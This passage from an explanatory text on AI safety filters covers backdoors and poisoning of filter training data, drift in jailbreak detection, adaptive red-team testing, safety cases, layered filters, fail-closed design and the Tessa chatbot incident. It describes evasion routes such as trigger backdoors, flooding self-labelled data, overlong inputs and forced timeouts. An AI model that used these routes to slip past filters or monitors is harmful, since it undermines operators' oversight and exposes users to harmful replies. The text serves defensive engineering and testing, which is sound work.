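An output filter can help because, in this proof, the model's harmful reply appears in plain text. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem against output filters for cases where the harm itself is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. They also conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. A probe reads the model's own activations, so the theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover it, but that doesn't show that probes work.

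### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also poison the filter's training data, adding or altering examples so that the filter learns something wrong. Some poisoning makes the filter less accurate overall, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal. Targeted poisoning makes the filter misclassify only a few chosen messages. A backdoor makes the filter give the label the attacker chose to any message that contains a particular pattern, called a trigger.

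Backdoors are hard to find because the filter behaves normally on any test message without the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks that work with correctly labelled examples, so the attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. They also cite a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data. Inspecting the finished model can therefore catch some backdoors but can't show that there are none.

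A designer can limit the damage by dividing the training data into separate parts and training a classifier on each. Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a message, and 80 vote "block". Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. With 29 poisoned examples, the worst result is 51 to 49, and the label stays "block". With a frozen encoder, this takes fairly little compute, because the software computes each embedding once and trains 100 small classifiers on the embeddings. But each classifier learns from only 1% of the data, and the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the encoder's own training data. The designer still needs to record where every dataset and model file came from and restrict who can change them.

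### Drift

A filter can also get worse without anyone attacking it directly, because people's methods change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a language model's safety training) and 19,650 harmless prompts, all from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If all 1,000 harmful messages a day on the example chatbot were jailbreaks of this kind, the filter would go from missing 2 a day to missing 55.

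At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained every week caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for one that was never retrained. It made no difference whether people labelled the new data or the detector used its own verdicts as labels.

The result may not carry over to a filter under attack. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They also built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 templates, sampling the templates according to votes on a website, so a detector would often receive a template it had already learned. A more varied set could be harder for a detector to keep up with.

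Self-labelling is also risky when attackers do adapt. If a harmful message gets through, the software stores it as a harmless example, and the next version of the filter learns to allow messages like it. Someone who finds one such message can send many copies and so poison the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same danger in industrial control systems, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data collected during use. An operator can reduce the risk by having people check a sample of the labels, removing near-duplicates, and limiting how many examples come from one account.

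Piet and colleagues also built a monitor for attacks unlike any in the training data. When the language model gives a harmful reply, the monitor tests whether the same prompt also gets harmful replies to other known harmful questions. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of about 1%, which is worse than the retrained detector, but it found some new attacks the detector missed.

### Testing against people who adapt

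Researchers have often tested defences only against existing attacks, and others have then broken those defences with attacks designed to defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues mention one study that got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. They recommend adaptive testing, in which the testers know how the defence works and design their attacks around it. For a safety filter, this means writing inputs designed to make that particular filter misclassify them.

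1. **Define success.** An attack succeeds only if the filter returns "allow" and the message still gets a harmful reply from the language model that the filter guards. Without the second condition, a test would count messages that lost their harmful meaning.

2. **Choose the testers.** They should not have built the filter, and they need a full description of it, including any fallback or retraining process. Some should work by hand and others with optimisation software, since real attackers may do either.

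3. **State the budget.** The plan should fix the number of harmful requests, the hours of work, the computing time and the queries allowed per request. If the operator limits how many messages an account can send, the query budget should allow for an attacker with several accounts.

4. **Test each level of access separately.** Testers with only the labels show what an outsider could do. Testers with scores show what would happen if the scores leaked, and testers with the weights show the worst case. If the weights are public, the worst case is also the ordinary one. Testers without the weights should still be free to practise on similar public models.

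5. **Report successes with the budget.** Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests, with 1,000 queries each and 40 hours in total. They get 4 past the filter with labels only, 15 with scores and 60 with the weights. The operator should publish all three results, because an average would hide how much depends on keeping the weights secret. For the 4 successes, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 10%. It allows for the choice of requests, but not for the possibility that better testers would have found more.

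6. **Retrain and test again.** The designer adds some of the successful attacks to the training data with the correct label and keeps the rest for testing. This usually makes the filter more resistant but less accurate on ordinary messages, so the designer has to choose a new threshold and measure both error rates again. Testers then need a new budget to attack the retrained filter, because blocking the old attacks may only mean that it has learned to recognise them.

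The operator should repeat the test on a schedule, since drift can make a filter worse within months. The operator should also repeat it when the language model behind the filter is replaced, even if the filter hasn't changed.

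## Putting the guarantee into a safety case

An operator who has both a proof about the filter's outputs and measurements of its errors still has to decide whether to run it. Safety engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. A UK Ministry of Defence standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The first step is to work out which hazards the design removes and which it only makes less likely.

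### Removing one hazard and reducing another

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) proposed design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, least privilege, is that every program should have only the permissions its job requires. A safety filter's job is to return one of a few labels, so it doesn't need to write free text or access the internet.

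Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, developed a similar idea after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid. Kletz argued that engineers should first reduce the amount of dangerous material on site, then add alarms and valves to contain the rest. He summed this up as "what you don't have, can't leak". Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. A filter with no text output follows the same approach because it produces no text that would need to be contained.

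A design can be inherently safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced refrigerants that were toxic or flammable, but turned out to damage the ozone layer. An operator who replaces a generative guard with a less accurate encoder makes a similar trade, since the new filter can't write harmful text but lets more of it through.

The hierarchy of controls comes from workplace safety and ranks protective measures from most to least reliable. The table applies it to a workshop that uses a toxic solvent and to the example chatbot's two hazards.

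| Control | Workshop | Harmful text written by the filter | Harmful text that passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the solvent | Use a filter with no text output | Give the chatbot only pre-written replies |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Use a guard that writes one word instead of an explanation | Use a language model with less dangerous knowledge |
| Engineering controls | Install an extractor hood | Have code restrict a guard to the label set | Install a safety filter |
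| Administrative controls | Limit each worker's exposure | Review every change to the guard | Have people check samples of traffic |
| Protective equipment | Wear a respirator | Put a warning beside the guard's text | Put a warning beside the chatbot's replies |

An embedding classifier eliminates the first hazard but only reduces the second, for which it is an engineering control, like an extractor hood that lets some fumes escape. When code restricts a guard's output to the labels, the guard has the same guarantee as the embedding classifier, but it ranks lower because it can still write text if someone switches the restriction off.

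### When the removed hazard is small

Eliminating a hazard is worth little if the hazard was already small. In most products, nobody reads what a generative guard writes; the operator's code looks for the verdict and discards the text. Suppose a guard on the example chatbot writes something other than a verdict once in 100,000 messages, or ten times a day. If the code treats each of these outputs as "block", the worst result is ten wrong refusals a day.

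Accuracy can matter far more than the output guarantee. If the two PromptShield filters caught harmful messages as often as they caught prompt injections, an operator who chose the encoder over the language model for that guarantee would let through 338 more harmful messages a day at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the text a filter writes isn't passed on to people or other systems, this objection is correct, and the operator should choose mainly on accuracy and cost.

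The guarantee matters more when an agent or a user would read what the guard writes. If an agent reads the guard's explanation of why it blocked a web page, the explanation can pass on an instruction hidden in that page, as an error message can. If users see the explanation, the guard is writing text for them as a chatbot does, and the operator needs another filter to check it.

Code that allows the filter to output only two labels also limits an attacker who takes control of the filter's model, for instance by poisoning its training data. The attacker can choose the label and nothing else, whereas a filter that writes freely could send any text to whatever software or person receives its output. If the attacker can edit the surrounding code, this protection fails for either kind of filter.

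None of these situations justifies using a much less accurate encoder, because the operator can restrict a guard's output in code and keep its accuracy. Using an encoder doesn't always mean giving up accuracy, either. In the test by Jeon and colleagues, the smaller encoder missed fewer harmful replies than Llama Guard 4 at about the same false positive rate.

### A published safety case for misuse safeguards

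*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The assistant has input and output classifiers, training to refuse harmful requests, identity checks and account bans. The developer pays people who report ways around the safeguards and updates the models every 24 hours.

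The main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of such harm above a set threshold. Smaller claims support it, and each has its own evidence. For example, the developer's test is useful only if its harmful requests resemble those of real attackers, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and the testers are at least as skilled as the novices.

The testers record how long it takes them to get harmful requests answered. An "uplift model" then converts this time into risk. For each situation, the risk is the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The uplift is

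risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant

Suppose an attack requires answers to 60 harmful requests, and a novice using an assistant without safeguards sends three a day. That takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another half day per request, the attack takes 50 days. Of ten people who try each year, six are willing to spend 20 days, but on average only 0.5 would spend 50. If those who finish succeed 10% of the time, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.6 a year to 0.05. If novices with no assistant would succeed 0.02 times a year, the uplift is 0.03 successes a year. Multiplying that by the damage from each success gives the expected extra damage per year.

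The printed equation for the risk with no assistant appears to contain a mistake, which anyone copying the formulas would need to correct. It uses the success rate for an assistant without safeguards. In this example, that would give an uplift of 0.05 − 0.6, a negative number, which would imply that releasing the assistant reduces risk.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets round the safeguards for any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who fixes problems within one month would be in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in their safety case is expert judgement.

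The argument doesn't transfer well to the example chatbot. A poison recipe takes only one request, so the same safeguards would delay the user by half a day, and a response that takes a month would come far too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. The chatbot's operator needs claims about how many harmful messages get through each day.

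### A safety case for the example chatbot

This safety case supports the claim that the filter is acceptably safe for a public text chatbot running its current language model. The test results are invented, and each limit is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter returns only "allow" or "block" (provable) | Every return statement gives one of two fixed strings | The reviewed code, and a hash showing that the same version is running | New code, a new fallback, or a model file that can run programs |
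| Nothing else leaves the filter (inspected) | An auditor traced and closed every other route | The completed audit table and the canary test | A new field, log or error handler |
| The filter's labels trigger only approved responses (provable) | "Allow" forwards the message and "block" shows a fixed refusal | The calling code and the approved refusal text | An unreviewed edit, or a refusal written by a language model |
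| No message reaches the language model without an "allow" (provable) | The calling code forwards a message only if that exact label arrives in time | The calling code, and tests that crash and delay the filter | New calling code, or a second route to the language model |
| The filter misses at most 12% of harmful messages (measured) | The test messages came from recent traffic and played no part in training or in setting the threshold | 100 misses among 1,000 harmful messages | Retraining, a new threshold, or a change in what people send |
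| The filter blocks at most 0.2% of harmless messages (measured) | As above | 10 blocks among 10,000 harmless messages | As above, or a new group of users |
| The chatbot gives at most 31 harmful replies a day (measured) | The language model refuses most of the harmful messages that the filter misses | 20 harmful replies to the same 1,000 harmful messages | A new language model, or more harmful traffic |
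| Outsiders get at most 10% of harmful requests past the filter and answered (measured) | Independent testers saw only the labels and had 1,000 queries per request | 4 successes in 100 requests | Leaked scores or weights, a larger budget, or better attacks |

The provable claims hold for every message, including an attacker's, while the measured claims hold only for messages and attackers like those in the tests. The claim that nothing else leaves the filter is less certain than a proof, because the auditor may have missed a way for information to get out.

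Keeping the two kinds of claim separate stops readers from assuming that the error rates are as certain as the proof. Even a perfect proof about the filter's outputs doesn't lower the limit of 31 harmful replies a day. Someone has to decide whether that number is tolerable for the kind of harm involved. For example, 31 insults might be acceptable, while a single set of working instructions for a weapon would not be.

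*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes an inability case, which is an argument that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm, from a control case, which is an argument that protective measures will stop a capable model from causing it. Developers usually support an inability case with tests, which may not reveal everything a model can do. The claim about the filter's output is an inability case that a reviewer can settle by reading the code. The claims about missed harm belong in a control case.

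OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and not the use of finished models. The guidelines therefore provide no evidence about a filter, but a filter's operator can borrow some of the procedures.

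A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes several safeguards against a flawed safety case. A team member who didn't write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

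For the chatbot, the dissenter might ask whether the 1,000 harmful test messages include other languages, or whether an old version of the app still sends messages straight to the language model. If an old version does, a claim the table marks as provable could be false, because the proof covers only the code the reviewer read.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises OpenAI's list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on lists of known risks. A filter's operator has the same problem with attacks, since nobody can list every way to disguise a harmful message, but the list of labels is complete because the designer wrote it.

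### Adding a second filter

An operator who finds 31 harmful replies a day too many might add a second filter and block a message if either filter returns "block". Suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful messages. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But if they miss exactly the same messages, the second filter adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. In general,

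share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Harmful messages missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 10 |
| 40% | 4% | 40 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 10% | 100 |

Filters often make the same errors because they were built from the same public encoder or trained on the same datasets. Even filters built independently may both miss a request that is cleverly disguised or written in a rare language. Two filters that classify different text, such as one for the user's message and one for the reply, are more likely to fail on different cases.

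The operator can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same harmful messages and counting those that both miss. The overlap between the filter's misses and the language model's failures to refuse can be measured in the same way. Suppose the model answers 5% of all harmful messages when there is no filter. Multiplying this by the filter's 10% miss rate predicts 5 harmful replies per 1,000 harmful messages, but the test in the safety case found 20. The messages that the filter missed were also harder for the model to recognise as harmful, so it answered 20% of them.

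Attackers can search for messages that pass both filters, which makes the filters fail together more often, so testers have to attack the two together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends several layers of protection to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. This is sound advice, but a safety case can't assume that the layers fail independently until someone has measured how often they fail together.

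A second filter can also block more harmless messages. If each filter blocks 0.1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, the pair blocks about 1,997 harmless messages a day instead of 999. If both filters block the same harmless messages, the number stays at 999. Similar filters add few wrong blocks, but they also catch little extra harm.

### Failing closed

A filter fails closed if it blocks messages it can't label, and fails open if it lets them through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended failing closed, under the name "fail-safe defaults". *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but never lets outsiders in.

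The software that calls the filter has to refuse the message if the filter crashes or doesn't respond by a deadline, such as half a second. It must also ignore an "allow" that arrives after the deadline, or it could release a message that the user has already seen refused.

If an input is too long, a filter may silently cut off the end and still return a label, so an attacker could put the harmful request after the cut. The software should count the tokens before calling the filter. It can scan a long message in segments and block the message if any segment is labeled "block", but four segments with a false positive rate of 0.1% each give a rate of up to 0.4% for the whole message. If a message exceeds a fixed maximum length, the software should refuse it and tell the user to shorten it.

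If the filter fails closed on one message in 1,000, the chatbot refuses another 999 harmless messages a day, as many as a false positive rate of 0.1% would. During a one-hour outage, about 42 harmful and 41,600 harmless messages arrive. If a missed harmful message is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, failing open for that hour is as bad as about 4,200 wrong blocks, while failing closed causes about 41,600.

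Failing open looks better on those numbers, but they hold only if harmful messages don't become more common during the outage. Attackers who notice the outage can send as many as they like, and about 416 harmful messages in that hour would make failing open as bad as failing closed. An attacker may also be able to cause the failure with a message that takes too long to process. If the system let such messages through, anyone could turn off the filter for their own requests.

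The operator should therefore always fail closed when a particular message causes the failure. For a general outage, a backup filter is better than failing open or closed, and a notice that the chatbot is temporarily unavailable is better than thousands of refusals that look like accusations. People can also cause failures deliberately to keep others from using the chatbot, so the operator needs to limit each account's computing time.

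OpenAI has accepted similar burdens in its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. When it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Its later guidelines reportedly call for software to pause training automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, which is safer because the pause doesn't depend on staff being available.

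### Tessa and change control

In 2023, a chatbot called Tessa gave dieting advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), researchers built Tessa with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). The version they tested could give only a limited number of pre-written replies, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said that by design it "couldn't go off the rails".

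Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had an eating disorder, tried Tessa in May. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat at most 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, blamed Cass, the company that ran Tessa, saying it had changed the chatbot without NEDA's knowledge or approval so that Tessa could generate new answers. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, confirmed that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, but said that NEDA's contract covered the change. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) still described Tessa as not built with generative AI, so the chatbot's public description was out of date.

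Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation, had already complained about Tessa in October 2022. She reported that it had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with healthy ones. Rauws said that this reply was pre-written and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Ostroff blamed NEDA, which she thought had either written the reply or failed to test the chatbot properly.

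If Rauws is right, Tessa failed in two ways. The upgrade removed the guarantee that the chatbot would give only replies from its list, and before that, the list contained a harmful reply. A safety filter would fail in the first way if its supplier added a written explanation to the verdict, and in the second if its fixed refusal contained a harmful sentence.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. Tessa's supplier had no such motive, but according to NEDA it removed the safeguard while improving the product.

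No change should go live until someone has checked every claim it could invalidate. Changing the threshold requires measuring the error rates again but doesn't affect the proof about the outputs. Changing the filter's code requires revisiting both the proof and the audit. If a supplier runs the filter, the contract should require notice and written approval before every upgrade, including those the supplier considers minor.

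A contract can't stop a mistaken upgrade, so the operator should also check the supplier's output in its own code:

```
label = supplier_filter(text)
if label not in ["allow", "block"]:
    label = "block"
```

The supplier can then replace its entire system without adding any possible outputs. NEDA's website could have applied the same check by displaying only replies that matched one on a list the psychologists had approved. This would have blocked the generated dieting advice but allowed the advice about snacks if it was on the list.
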